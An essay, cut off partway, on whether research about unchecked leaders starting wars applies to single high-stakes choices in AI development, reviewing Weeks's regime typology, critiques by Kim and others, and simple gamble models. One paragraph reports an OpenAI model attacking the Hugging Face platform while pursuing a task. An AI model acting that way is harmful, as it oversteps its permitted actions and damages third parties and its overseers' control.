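# Single decisions in AI development and what research on leaders and war can say about them

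## Why AI development seems unlike starting a war

Political scientists have found that leaders whom no one can remove or punish start more military disputes than other leaders do. A few presidents, party leaders and chief executives now have a large say over artificial intelligence (AI), a technology that could do great harm. But it may not follow that the same kind of leader would gamble with AI, because AI mostly advances without anything like the order to attack that begins a war.

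### How companies build frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, which can write, reason, code and carry out long tasks on a computer. A frontier developer is a company or state body that builds them, and most are currently companies. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, Sarah Kreps points out that commercial developers lead much of the most advanced work, and that their timelines and incentives can differ from those of governments.

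Developers train AI models in data centers, buildings full of specialized chips, which some developers own and others rent. Before training starts, staff and contract workers collect an enormous amount of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. Engineers call the first big training run pre-training. The model is a network of connections with adjustable strengths, called weights. It processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training software changes the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

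Initial training produces a rough base model, which engineers then refine in post-training. They train it further on specialized material and use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outputs and penalizes it for bad ones. They test and adjust it repeatedly until they are satisfied with the results. Other engineers connect the model to filters, web browsers and other software to make a usable product.

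After that, people start to use it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Internal deployment means that the developer's own staff use the model, often well before the public hears of it. External deployment, or release, can mean offering the model through a website or a paid connection while keeping it on machines the company controls. A developer can also publish the weights for anyone to download, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Either way, developers keep collecting feedback and updating the system.

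AI development involves many people, including engineers, workers who label data, firms that rent out chips, investors who pay for the chips and, increasingly, outside testers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four such testing groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The stages of development overlap, and different developers sometimes carry them out. Even the pre-training run, the step that most resembles a launch, matters less than it did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the improvement since January 2025 to post-training and to extra computing power at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer initial training. This is incremental development, meaning progress through many small technical and commercial steps, none of which settles the outcome.

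### The objection: nobody chose the race

War researchers study a very different sort of event. Most studies of who starts conflicts count militarized disputes, in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another. The standard list, the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, covers 1816 to 2014. A threat or an attack has a date, a target and a government behind it, so researchers can ask who led that government and what that leader stood to lose.

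It is hard to find a comparable date for the start of the "AI race" between the United States and China, because no one person decided whether there would be a race. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America had to win the "AI War". But as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts, Wang and other technology executives had been making the same case for years. Officials adopted the language, investors put in money, and engineers kept improving existing models.

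In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) go further and reject the word "race" altogether. They argue that AI competition has no finish line, only an "ongoing accumulation" of capabilities, and that knowledge spreads too fast for one step to be decisive. Google published the transformer, the network design behind most current models, in 2017, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept quiet about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. The writer Scott Alexander made an older version of the argument in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, where he wrote that electricity, cars and computers all developed through a long series of small improvements, and that although some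 inventors got rich, no country won a lasting hold over the others by being first.

Fear of punishment may also restrain leaders less in AI development than in war. Jessica Weeks, a political scientist at the University of Wisconsin, argues in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that some dictators have to be careful about using force because insiders in their own regimes can hold them accountable. This requires a decision that the insiders can point to. If harm from AI builds up through thousands of choices by engineers, investors and managers, there may be no one to blame. Fear of blame would then restrain no one, and it would matter very little whether a leader could be punished.

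The objection has exceptions, some of which Arbel and Tokson grant. Leads in stealth aircraft and in the most advanced chip-making machines have lasted for decades because they depend on factories and manufacturing know-how that rivals cannot easily copy. AI that improves itself might also turn a small lead into a large one, so the decision to start early could matter a great deal. Arbel and Tokson doubt that the gains would compound fast enough. Even if they are wrong, the objection is correct about most of the daily work at a frontier developer, and anyone who wants to apply the research on war to AI has to start by conceding it.

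### Moments that look like one leader's choice

Gradual processes still lead to moments when somebody has to say yes or no. In war, states build up weapons and grievances over years, with many people contributing, and then a leader decides whether to give the order. Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues, argues that competition over AI might make leaders afraid, overconfident or hostile, but that a leader would still have to conclude that force was a good idea before fighting began. Arbel and Tokson also leave room for a decision about war in the ordinary sense. They think the only way to win a military AI race for good would be to disable the competitor permanently, by conquest, destruction or the threat of annihilation.

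Companies already face smaller choices of this kind. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a task. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some of its frontier work, including internal activity on its upcoming model Astra, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. That run had been one more step in a long series until someone stopped it. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this type. A company can therefore turn a routine step in incremental development into a deliberate yes-or-no choice by requiring someone to sign off on it first.

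Most such choices are too small to compare with starting a war. A decision point, as the term is used here, is a moment when one leader or a small group makes a yes-or-no choice with large consequences for AI development. Four candidates stand out:

- A national leader can launch a state megaproject, a very large, centrally directed government program to build advanced AI.
- A government can take control of a developer, either by nationalization, which means taking ownership of the company, or by partial forms that give it control without full ownership.
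- The people in charge of a developer can release a system that they know to be dangerous.
- A leader can order an attack on a rival's data centers as a preventive strike, meant to stop the rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

None of these is far-fetched. *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes advocates of a large American national project to build AI powerful enough to give the United States a decisive advantage over everyone else. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, the first of the company's models to reach that level, and described stronger safeguards for its release. The rating means that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Mueller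 lists data centers, laboratories, chip factories and power supplies among the likely targets of a preventive strike.

The four decisions resemble starting a war to different degrees, depending on how concentrated authority is, whether there is a clear threshold to cross, whether the leader recognizes the danger, how easily the leader can avoid the personal consequences of failure, and how hard the decision is to reverse.

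### Regimes, risk appetite and insulation

The research on war sorts non-democracies by who can punish the leader. In a personalist regime, one leader controls appointments and the security forces, and no group can reliably remove or punish that leader. In an institutionalized autocracy, a party or an officer corps has that power. *Jessica Weeks*, a profile in her university's alumni magazine, On Wisconsin, explains the shorter names Weeks uses. "Bosses" and "strongmen" are unchecked personal rulers, a "machine" is a regime with influential political elites, and a "junta" is one with influential military elites. Machines and juntas are both institutionalized autocracies. Democracies are a separate category because their leaders answer to voters, legislatures and courts.

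Risk appetite is how large a chance of serious loss a leader accepts for a given possible gain. Insulation is a leader's ability to escape the personal consequences of a failed decision. People often confuse these with each other and with the leader's beliefs about the odds. It is better to ask separately what a leader wants (including how much risk the leader will accept to get it), what the leader believes about the chance of success, and how failure would affect the leader personally.

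Suppose a hypothetical leader weighs gains and losses evenly, values success at 10, and counts the harm that failure would do to the country as a loss of 10. If failure brings no personal loss, the gamble is worth taking whenever the chance of success is above 50 percent. If failure also brings a personal loss of 20, from losing office or going to prison, the total loss is 30 and the chance of success has to be above 75 percent. At an estimated chance of 60 percent, a leader who faces no personal loss goes ahead and one who does holds back, although they have the same risk appetite. The second leader will also go ahead if advisers push the estimate up to 80 percent, or if the leader values success at 25 instead of 10. In each case where a leader goes ahead, an outside observer would see a bold leader.

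The calculation also assumes that the leader loses nothing by not acting. Mueller stresses that a decision to attack is a choice between attacking and the status quo, and gives the example of Japan in 1941, where desperation about the alternative led to a disastrous war. Suppose the exposed leader expects to lose 10 by waiting, because a rival will get there first. The required chance of success then falls from 75 percent to 50, with no change in the leader's character or in the penalty for failure. This is one reason talk of a race matters even if Arbel and Tokson are right that no race exists. Mueller thinks the danger of attack depends less on the real pace of AI progress than on what decision-makers believe about it.

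Public statements rarely reveal which of these explains a decision. Arbel and Tokson quote the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, saying of military AI that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people intend. His statement sounds like a judgment about odds, but it could equally come from a strong wish for military superiority or a willingness to accept dangers that would deter other people.

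In personalist regimes, it is especially hard to separate the effect of a leader's position from the effect of the leader's character. Weeks argues that nobody can reliably restrain these leaders, and that the kind of person who rises to the top of such a regime tends to be readier to use force. The implications for AI depend on which factor matters more. If it is the lack of restraint, a careful person in an unchecked position is still a worry, and stronger checks should help. If it is the kind of person who gains power, it would be more useful to look at how a country or a company picks its leaders.

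The person making the choice may be a company executive rather than a politician. A president or party leader would decide on a megaproject or a preventive strike, but the developer normally decides whether to release an AI system. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board provides oversight. "Personalist regime" is a term for states and does not transfer neatly to a firm, but risk appetite and insulation from punishment do. One should ask whether a board could really dismiss the chief executive after a disaster, and also what the board and the investors would punish. Weeks makes a similar point about dictatorships, where officers are less skeptical of military force than civilian insiders are. A chief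 executive whose investors care mainly about falling behind could be punished for being slow, and that threat could make a dangerous release more likely.

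## Which leaders start military disputes, and how strong the evidence is

Much of the evidence that unchecked leaders start more disputes comes from Weeks's article *Strongmen and Straw Men* and the 2014 book that extends it, *Dictators at War and Peace*. Most earlier researchers had compared democracies with all other countries as a single group. Weeks compared dictatorships with one another, and found that some kinds start disputes far more often than others and that one kind is about as restrained as a democracy. *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (2016) contains long reviews of the book by Reiter, Downes and colleagues, and a reply from Weeks. The exchange and later statistical work leave some of her findings much better supported than others.

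### How Weeks classified regimes and counted disputes

Weeks classifies the Soviet Union under Khrushchev as a machine and Argentina, when it invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, as a junta. Both are regimes that can punish their leaders. Unchecked rulers are either bosses, who are civilians, such as Stalin or Saddam Hussein, or strongmen, who come from the military, such as Idi Amin in Uganda.

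Outsiders cannot directly observe whether a leader is safe from colleagues, so Weeks uses an index. The political scientist Barbara Geddes had compiled answers to a long list of yes-or-no questions about how dictatorships work, and Weeks picked eight that bear on personal power. These include whether people get high office through the leader's personal favor, whether the leader controls the security forces, and whether the ruling party's top committee merely approves the leader's decisions. A regime with a larger share of yes answers counts as more personalist. Weeks uses other questions, about the role of officers in government, to separate military regimes from civilian ones.

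None of the eight questions is about foreign policy, which matters because an index that counted aggression abroad could not help explain it. But one is whether the regime has killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers. The answer is more likely to be yes for a violent leader, so the index probably measures some of the leader's character as well as position.

Weeks then looks at directed pairs of states in each year from 1946 to 1999, so Iraq's behavior toward Kuwait in 1990 is one observation and Kuwait's behavior toward Iraq that year is another. A state initiates a dispute if it makes the first militarized move, which happens in only a tiny fraction of the observations.

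### The size of the difference

The full model in *Strongmen and Straw Men* uses 766,272 observations to compare each type of dictatorship with democracies, adjusting for other influences on conflict such as military power and distance.

| Regime | Who can punish the leader | Coefficient | Odds of starting a dispute, relative to a democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongman | Nobody, reliably | 0.832 | about 2.3 times |
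| Boss | Nobody, reliably | 0.649 | about 1.9 times |
| Junta | Military officers | 0.515 | about 1.7 times |
| Machine | Civilian elites | −0.459 | about 0.6 times |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Even strongmen rarely start a dispute with any given country in a given year, and for events this rare, odds and probabilities are almost the same. If a democracy had a 1-in-1,000 chance of starting a dispute with a given country in a given year, an otherwise similar strongman would have a chance of about 2.3 in 1,000, and a machine about 0.6 in 1,000.

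Subtracting one coefficient from another compares two types of dictatorship directly. Among civilian regimes, a boss, whom no one can punish, has about three times a machine's odds of starting a dispute. The gap is much smaller among military regimes, where a strongman's odds are only about 1.4 times a junta's. A junta's odds are also closer to a boss's than to a machine's, even though officers can remove a junta's leader. Accountability alone cannot explain this pattern, which fits Weeks's view that officers are less skeptical of force than civilians are.

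These figures come largely from comparing different countries, which may differ in many ways besides their regimes. Weeks therefore also runs a version with fixed effects, which compares each pair of states with itself over time. This tests, for example, whether a country became more likely to threaten a particular neighbor when a boss took over. The coefficient is 0.321 for bosses and 0.287 for strongmen, which means their odds of starting a dispute are about 1.4 and 1.3 times those of a democracy. The strongman result is significant only at the 10 percent level, meaning that if strongmen made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least that far from zero up to one time in ten.

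The boss coefficient falls by about half and the strongman coefficient by about two thirds in the model with fixed effects. One likely reason is that some countries quarrel with the same neighbors for decades, whoever is in charge. If such countries also tend to have personalist leaders, the first model's coefficients partly reflect those quarrels rather than the type of regime. But fixed effects also discard information. Pairs that never had a dispute drop out, and a country that had a strongman for the whole period provides no evidence of how it would have behaved without one. The two models also use different samples, so their coefficients are not strictly comparable. It seems reasonable to treat a 30 to 40 percent increase in the odds as the cautious estimate and a doubling as the generous one.

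Even the cautious estimate could mislead if the threat of conflict helps to cause personalism. A leader who faces a growing threat may use it to gather power. *The onset of civil armed conflicts and personalization of power in dictatorships* (2026) argues that conflicts inside a country give the dictator this opening by changing what elites want and can do. Civil wars are not disputes between states, but a foreign threat could plausibly have the same effect, and fixed effects would not remove it.

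### Which explanations involve risk appetite

Weeks thinks that personalist regimes select for violent, ambitious leaders who believe force works, because people often reach unchecked power through coups, revolutions or civil wars. Advisers who depend on the leader for their jobs, and perhaps their lives, keep quiet about bad plans. A leader who controls the security forces can also lose a war and stay in office.

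Few of these factors depend on a leader's appetite for risk. Ambition makes a leader value winning more. Faith in force and silent advisers both raise the leader's estimate of the chance of success, and insulation reduces what the leader personally loses from failure. Risk appetite matters only through how leaders come to power, because someone who has gambled everything on a coup may be unusually willing to gamble again. But winning that long shot may instead have made them overconfident.

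The theory in the 2014 book doesn't treat risk appetite separately either. Hein Goemans, a political scientist at the University of Rochester and one of the reviewers in Reiter and colleagues, lists the four considerations it is built on: the benefits of winning, the costs of fighting, the costs of defeat and the likelihood of victory. He complains that because all four vary together with the type of regime, nobody can tell which of them makes machines more peaceful than juntas. The same problem applies to bosses and strongmen, because the statistics can show that these leaders start more disputes, but not whether they do so because they want more, believe worse information or fear the consequences less.

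The outcomes of the wars narrow the possible explanations a little. According to the book, bosses and strongmen are more likely than democracies to lose the wars they enter, and much more likely than constrained leaders to stay in office after a defeat. Their survival is direct evidence that they are insulated from the consequences of losing. The defeats are harder to interpret, because leaders will lose often if they knowingly accept a low chance of winning or if their generals have hidden the state of the army from them.

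Weeks's case studies suggest that advice is part of the answer. She contrasts Stalin's invasion of Finland and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait with North Vietnam's conduct of the Vietnam War, in which a group of civilian leaders consulted widely. Alex Weisiger, another reviewer, finds the North Vietnamese case convincing and accepts that the country's strategy was effective largely because its leaders had to answer to others. Goemans adds that rulers surrounded by flatterers may never receive information that contradicts their view of an enemy.

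A strongman can be well insulated from removal and still have a great deal to lose, because the chance of losing office is separate from what happens afterward. Alexandre Debs and Goemans found in earlier work that military dictators and monarchs tend to face worse fates after losing power, such as prison or death, than civilian dictators do. According to Kim's summary of their argument in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (2016), these rulers fear such an end even when it is unlikely. A small chance of execution might well frighten a leader more than an even chance of a comfortable retirement.

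### Evidence from leaders' lives and deaths

Regime labels reveal little about individuals, so other researchers have studied the leaders themselves. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks 2015) examines leaders who came to power through revolution. Such leaders should be unusually tolerant of risk, since failed revolutionaries usually end up dead or in prison. Colgan and Weeks argue that revolutions lead to conflict abroad chiefly when they produce a personalist dictatorship. If that is right, a leader's tolerance for risk is not enough on its own, and becomes dangerous when nobody can restrain the leader. The comparison is imperfect because the most domineering revolutionaries are also the most likely to get rid of their colleagues.

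*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam 2014) uses the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders from 1875 to 2004. Leaders who had served in the military but never seen combat were especially likely to start disputes and wars, as were former rebels. Kim takes the first result as support for Weeks's assumption that a military background makes people readier to use force. That seems right, but the lack of combat experience may also matter. A career officer who has never been in battle may have learned what armies can do without learning how much harm war does, which would affect their beliefs more than their willingness to take risks.

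Having been a rebel is probably the closest this literature comes to a measure of a leader's appetite for risk. People who join an armed rebellion accept a large chance of death for an uncertain gain, and they do so years before they lead a country. But rebels may also differ from other leaders in their grievances, ideology and enemies, all of which could cause conflict later.

Jones and Olken (2009), in *Hit or Miss?*, avoided some of these problems. They collected attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004 and compared the ones that succeeded with the ones that failed. Whether a bullet kills or misses is largely luck, so countries where the leader died should otherwise be much like countries where the leader lived. Later differences between the two groups can therefore be attributed to the killing. This is called a natural experiment because chance, rather than a researcher,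 determines which group each case falls into.

The clearest result was that a move toward democracy was 13 percentage points more likely after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt. Successful assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, but there was some evidence that they helped end large ones. Jones and Olken therefore give good reason to think that individual leaders can change history, but no reason to think that removing an autocrat generally makes a country more peaceful. The war results may also partly reflect the struggle for power or wish for revenge that an assassination can set off, and not only the change of leader.

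Nuclear latency is the technical ability to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly without yet having any. Some researchers have found that latent states start more conflicts than other states, while others have found no difference. *When personalism matters* (2024) offers an explanation for the disagreement. It finds that latent states under personalist rule are more likely to initiate conflict than latent states with other kinds of government, so studies that group the two together can easily find either result.

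The proposed mechanism is that the ruler comes to believe the possibility of building a bomb will deter retaliation, which makes attacking a neighbor seem less risky. In other regimes, voters or colleagues might question that belief or block the plan. *When personalism matters* contrasts its result with research that found no effect of leaders' hawkishness, meaning how strongly they favored military solutions, on whether latent states started disputes. Together, the two results suggest that a leader's position matters more than the leader's attitudes, but they are not strong evidence. Only about thirty states have ever been latent, and they are not a random sample, since personalist rulers are also more likely to pursue nuclear weapons.

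### Minor disputes and dangerous neighborhoods

Most militarized disputes fall far short of war. A warship entering disputed waters can count as one, and so can a threat that nobody carries out. Critics of the data note that some of the incidents happened without the leader's approval, which is a problem for a theory about leaders' decisions. The side that moves first is not always the aggressor, because a state that expects an attack may strike before it comes.

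Kim tests whether these problems affect the results. One set of models counts only disputes in which a state used force. Another uses a separate list of international crises that leaves out accidental and unauthorized clashes. A third is based on which state wanted to change the status quo, whoever moved first. Kim's main conclusions hold in all of them, so the small incidents do not seem to explain the results. These results still concern disputes, which do not always become wars. Goemans points out that one state can start a dispute but a war requires two, because the target may give in or offer a deal. Weeks replies in Reiter and colleagues that her theory concerns how much room for a deal exists. A leader who does not mind the costs of war, gains privately from it or overrates the chance of victory will accept fewer settlements, so bargaining can fail more easily. She agrees that others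 still have to work out how two particular regimes would bargain.

Kim's larger objection is that military regimes may fight more because they live in dangerous places. A country that disputes its borders with a neighbor needs a large army, and its government gives the officers money and independence. An army strong enough to defend the government can also overthrow it. The same threat can therefore produce both a military government and a series of disputes. Kim finds that juntas are two to three times as likely to emerge in countries with territorial rivals as in countries with no rivals. The other types of dictatorship show no similar systematic pattern in Kim's study.

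Kim then repeats the comparison using data from 1946 to 2000 and a newer classification of regimes. The table shows how the odds of starting a dispute, again relative to a democracy, change as Kim adds information about rivalries.

| Regime | No rivalries in the model | Territorial rivalries added | All rivalries added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boss | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Strongman | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
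| Junta | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Machine | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

Before Kim adds territorial rivalries to the model, juntas start significantly more disputes than machines. With those rivalries included, the difference is no longer statistically significant. The strongman effect remains after that change but almost disappears when Kim includes every kind of rivalry. The boss effect hardly changes. In models that allow each pair of states its own underlying level of hostility, a boss's odds of starting a dispute are more than three times a democracy's, and Kim reports similar results from fixed-effects models.

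Kim also splits the disputes by subject. Juntas and strongmen start more disputes than machines only when territory is at stake. If officers simply liked using force, we would expect them to start more disputes over other issues too. Bosses start more disputes than the other dictatorships only when the subject is something other than territory. That is hard to explain by bad borders, so it makes the case against civilian personalist rulers stronger than it was in Weeks's original article.

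This does not fully settle the question for military regimes. One of Kim's two lists of rivalries defines a rival as a state with which a country has had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. A strongman who keeps starting disputes with a neighbor will create such a rivalry, and adjusting for it then removes part of the effect the model is supposed to measure. Kim accepts that military rulers might start rivalries on purpose to strengthen their hold on power, and leaves the question to future research. Weeks had already argued against the idea that juntas look aggressive only because they arise in dangerous regions, and Weisiger finds her argument reasonable. Kim's evidence makes that argument harder to accept for juntas, but leaves open whether it holds for strongmen.

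In most of Kim's models of pairs of states, machine regimes also start more disputes than democracies do, with odds around 1.5 times as high in the versions that allow for underlying hostility. Weeks had estimated that they start fewer. The two researchers use different lists of regimes and classify some borderline cases differently, which is apparently enough to change the result.

### Problems with the types

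The four types leave out nearly 60 percent of the non-democratic country-years in Weeks's data. Weisiger counts 627 country-years under machines, 584 under strongmen, 548 under bosses and 294 under juntas. Another 1,475 belong to new or unstable regimes and 1,446 to other stable governments, including the Persian Gulf monarchies and Iran after 1979. Many of these countries are missing only because Geddes did not include them, and Weisiger thinks some, such as Iran with its powerful clerics, could reasonably count as machines. Weeks agrees that researchers should check whether her results hold up with better data. Kim's newer list fills some of the gap and treats monarchies as a separate type, which turns out to be the most peaceful of all.

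Machines also share much besides their institutions. More than 60 percent of the machine years belong to communist states, whose leaders may have avoided risky wars because they believed that history was on their side. Weisiger suggested this explanation, but in his preliminary test, non-communist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party, accounted for most of the result.

Weeks's book counts only eight wars fought by juntas, so a single judgment about how to classify them can change the result. Juntas lost three of the eight, a better record than bosses or strongmen have. Four of the eight were Japan's, and Weeks records three of those as draws. If she had treated them as one long failed war, as she does for Germany in the same period, juntas would have looked about as bad at war as personalist regimes.

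Japan also raises a more basic problem. Alexander Downes of George Washington University argues that Weeks's classification has no place for civilian leaders who answer to soldiers. In 1931 Japanese officers provoked a war in Manchuria against the prime minister's orders, and the constitution let the army or navy bring down a cabinet by withdrawing its minister. Weeks codes Japan as a machine in 1931 and as a junta by 1937, although the prime minister was still a civilian. She replies in Reiter and colleagues that the type depends on who can punish the leader. By 1937 Japanese politicians had seen naval officers assassinate one prime minister and army officers attempt a coup, so they knew they needed the military's support. She concedes that a civilian leader who shares power with the military may make worse decisions than a pure junta, and that her book does not consider this.

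Downes also questions whether some strongmen make the decisions themselves. Weeks treats Egypt's president Gamal Abdel Nasser as a strongman at the time of the 1967 war with Israel. In Downes's account, which draws on the political scientist Risa Brooks, Nasser was competing for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer, who sent troops into the Sinai without consulting him. Egypt lost and Nasser stayed in office, as Weeks's theory predicts, but the war may not have been a gamble by one secure leader. Weeks grants that Egypt is hard to classify and leaves the question to country experts.

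Both cases show that being punishable does not always make a leader careful. Officers who want a war can remove a leader for refusing to fight. Goemans describes another way this can happen, which he calls a gamble for resurrection. A ruler who already expects a coup followed by exile or prison would face much the same fate after losing a war, but winning might save him. Like a strongman who is safe whatever happens, this ruler has little to lose by going to war, but in his case that is because he already expects to be punished.

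Goemans's example is Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of the Argentine junta that invaded the Falklands. Of 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982, he reports, 38 percent left irregularly, and 76 percent of those suffered severe punishment, mostly exile. He thinks Galtieri had good reason to fear the navy's commander, Jorge Anaya, who had backed him on condition that he act on the islands. Weeks does not dispute the pressure from Anaya, but she found no evidence that Galtieri thought the invasion was hopeless, and notes that members of the junta had supported it before they took power. Galtieri did go to prison, but only after Argentina became a democracy, and for invading rather than for holding back. Weeks's argument is stronger on this point, because a desperate gamble requires a leader who expects to lose. Weisiger argues that the junta had sound reasons to expect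 that Britain would not fight for the islands. British officials had said in secret talks that they would give them up if the inhabitants agreed, and retaking them would mean landing troops thousands of miles from home.

Goemans also objects that Weeks uses data on pairs of countries, while her theory is about single countries. A regime that lasts for thirty years appears repeatedly with each possible target. These observations are not independent, so 766,272 of them contain much less information than the same number of independent ones would, and the results can look too certain. Weeks replies that distance, trade and shared interests are among the strongest predictors of conflict, and that they only make sense for pairs. Kim analyzes the data both ways and finds that, with one observation per country per year, bosses still start the most disputes, but machines, juntas and strongmen are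 statistically indistinguishable.

### How much weight the findings can bear

The result about bosses deserves the most confidence. It holds under two classifications of regimes, in data on pairs of countries and on single countries, and whether or not the model includes rivalries. The result about strongmen is plausible but depends on how the analysis treats their rivalries. The evidence is weaker still that military officers as such are more warlike, at least outside disputes over territory, and that machine regimes are as peaceful as democracies.

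That last claim matters for China, which Weeks generally classes as a machine after 1976. Dan Reiter, who introduces the exchange in Reiter and colleagues, takes this to suggest that China is unlikely to start dangerous disputes over Taiwan or the South China Sea. Kim's figures cast some doubt on this inference, which also holds only while the classification is correct. The data in Weeks's article end in 1999, and a regime can become more personalist without changing its name or constitution.

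Regime type cannot explain when a leader will attack. As Goemans points out, it stays the same for years while the same ruler keeps the peace in one year and attacks in another, so the threat or opportunity that prompts the attack must have another source. Nobody in this literature has measured risk appetite separately from ambition, bad information and safety from punishment, so a high rate of disputes is not evidence that a leader likes risk.

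## What makes a moment a leader's single choice

A leader's character can affect a decision only if the leader really makes it and someone else in the same position might have chosen differently. An order to invade usually seems to meet both conditions. The purchase of another thousand chips for a data center usually meets neither. Five tests help with the cases in between:

- Concentrated authority: one person or a small group can give the order without anyone else's consent.
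- A threshold: there is a definite line between acting and not acting, so somebody has to say yes or no.
- Recognized danger: the people deciding know beforehand that failure could be very costly.
- Insulation: the leader could escape most of the personal cost of failure.
- Difficulty of reversal: nobody could cheaply undo the decision if it went wrong.

The tests measure how much it matters who is in charge, not how dangerous the choice is. A buildup that nobody ordered can do as much harm as an attack.

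### A model of one gamble

Suppose a leader can accept or refuse a single gamble. It succeeds with probability *p* and brings a gain *G*. Otherwise it brings a loss *L*, but the leader feels only a share *a* of that loss because other people bear the rest. The leader acts when

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*aL* > 0.

Suppose the probability of success *p* is 0.6, the gain *G* is 10 and the loss *L* is 20. The expected gain is 6 and the expected loss is 8, of which the leader feels a share *a*, so the value of acting to the leader is 6 − 8*a*. The leader acts if *a* is below 0.75. A leader who would feel 90 percent of the loss therefore refuses the gamble, while one who would feel half of it accepts, even though the country as a whole can expect a net loss of 2.

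The smaller the share *a*, the better insulated the leader. A leader who expects prison after a failure has a high *a*, while Weeks's personalist rulers, who usually stay in office after losing a war, have a low one.

One simple way to include risk appetite is to multiply the felt loss by a separate weight *r*, which is 1 for a leader who weighs gains and losses evenly, higher for a cautious leader and lower for a bold one. The value of acting is then 6 − 8*ra*. A cautious leader with *r* = 2 acts only if *a* is below 0.375, while a bold leader with *r* = 0.5 acts even when feeling the whole loss.

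The calculation multiplies *a* and *r*, so an observer who sees only the decision cannot separate their effects. A cautious leader who feels 40 percent of the loss and an evenhanded one who feels 80 percent get the same result, and both refuse. Research on war has the same problem.

Neither number matters much when the odds strongly favor success or failure. With the same stakes and *r* at 1, a leader who feels the whole loss needs a chance of success above 67 percent, while one who feels a quarter of it needs only 33 percent. Both refuse below 33 percent and accept above 67 percent, so insulation changes the decision only between those two thresholds.

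### How the tests enter the model

Authority determines whose judgment counts. One unusually bold member rarely changes the result when seven people decide by majority vote, but nobody can outvote a bold leader who decides alone.

Without a threshold, nobody weighs the whole gain against the whole loss. A manager who approves the next version of an AI model compares it with the current version, and the difference usually looks small. The manager might decide differently if asked whether to build the final system at all.

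The leader also has to see the danger. A leader who puts the chance of success at 95 percent gets a value of 9.5 − *a*, which is positive whether they feel all of the loss or none of it. If the estimate is badly wrong, the fault lies in the information or the advice, and most other leaders would have made the same mistake with the same briefing.

Even a ruler insulated from blame for a lost war would not survive an AI disaster that killed everyone. For dangers of that size, *a* cannot be low, however secure the leader's position, and the leader's beliefs about the odds of disaster matter more than the threat of punishment.

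Being able to reverse a decision reduces the possible loss. If a government could undo three quarters of the damage, *L* would fall to 5 and the value would be 6 − 2*a*, so all evenhanded leaders would accept, however insulated they were. People can also test a reversible measure on a small scale, which makes the decision depend less on the leader's temperament.

### One choice or a hundred steps

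Suppose a technology advances through 100 separate steps of equal size. The leader decides only five of them, and engineers, investors and managers approve the other 95. A bold leader who approves all five finishes with 100 steps, and a cautious one who refuses all five finishes with 95. If the whole program had depended on one yes-or-no choice by the leader, the bold leader would have finished with 100 steps and the cautious one with none.

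The difference is small only if the steps are separate. If the later steps cannot happen without one of the five, refusing that step stops them all, and the series does contain a decision point.

There is evidence against two other assumptions in the example: that the leader has no influence over the other 95 steps, and that a war is nothing like a series of steps.

### Wars also grow out of routines

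Many wars come at the end of a crisis in which officials and officers have already narrowed the choices. *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1968), by the political scientist Graham Allison, examines how this happens. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade. The paper explains the American response in three ways.

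The rational policy model treats a government as one person who picks the best means to a goal. On this account, President Kennedy and his advisers considered six options, from doing nothing to invading, and chose the blockade because it was firm without being an attack. The organizational process model treats government action as the output of large organizations that follow their own routines. In the bureaucratic politics model, government action results from bargaining among officials who have different jobs and see different sides of the problem.

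The air strike that Kennedy did not order shows why the routines matter. Most of his advisers, and at first Kennedy, liked a limited strike on the missile sites. The Air Force, which already had plans for attacking Cuba, proposed a much larger operation against missile sites, storage depots, airports and artillery that might take 500 flights. It had classed the missiles as "mobile" and assumed that only extensive bombing was sure to destroy them. During the second week, civilian experts found that moving a missile took six days, and the limited strike became a real option again. By then Kennedy had chosen the blockade, partly because he believed a limited strike was impossible and partly because a surprise attack would have looked like Pearl Harbor.

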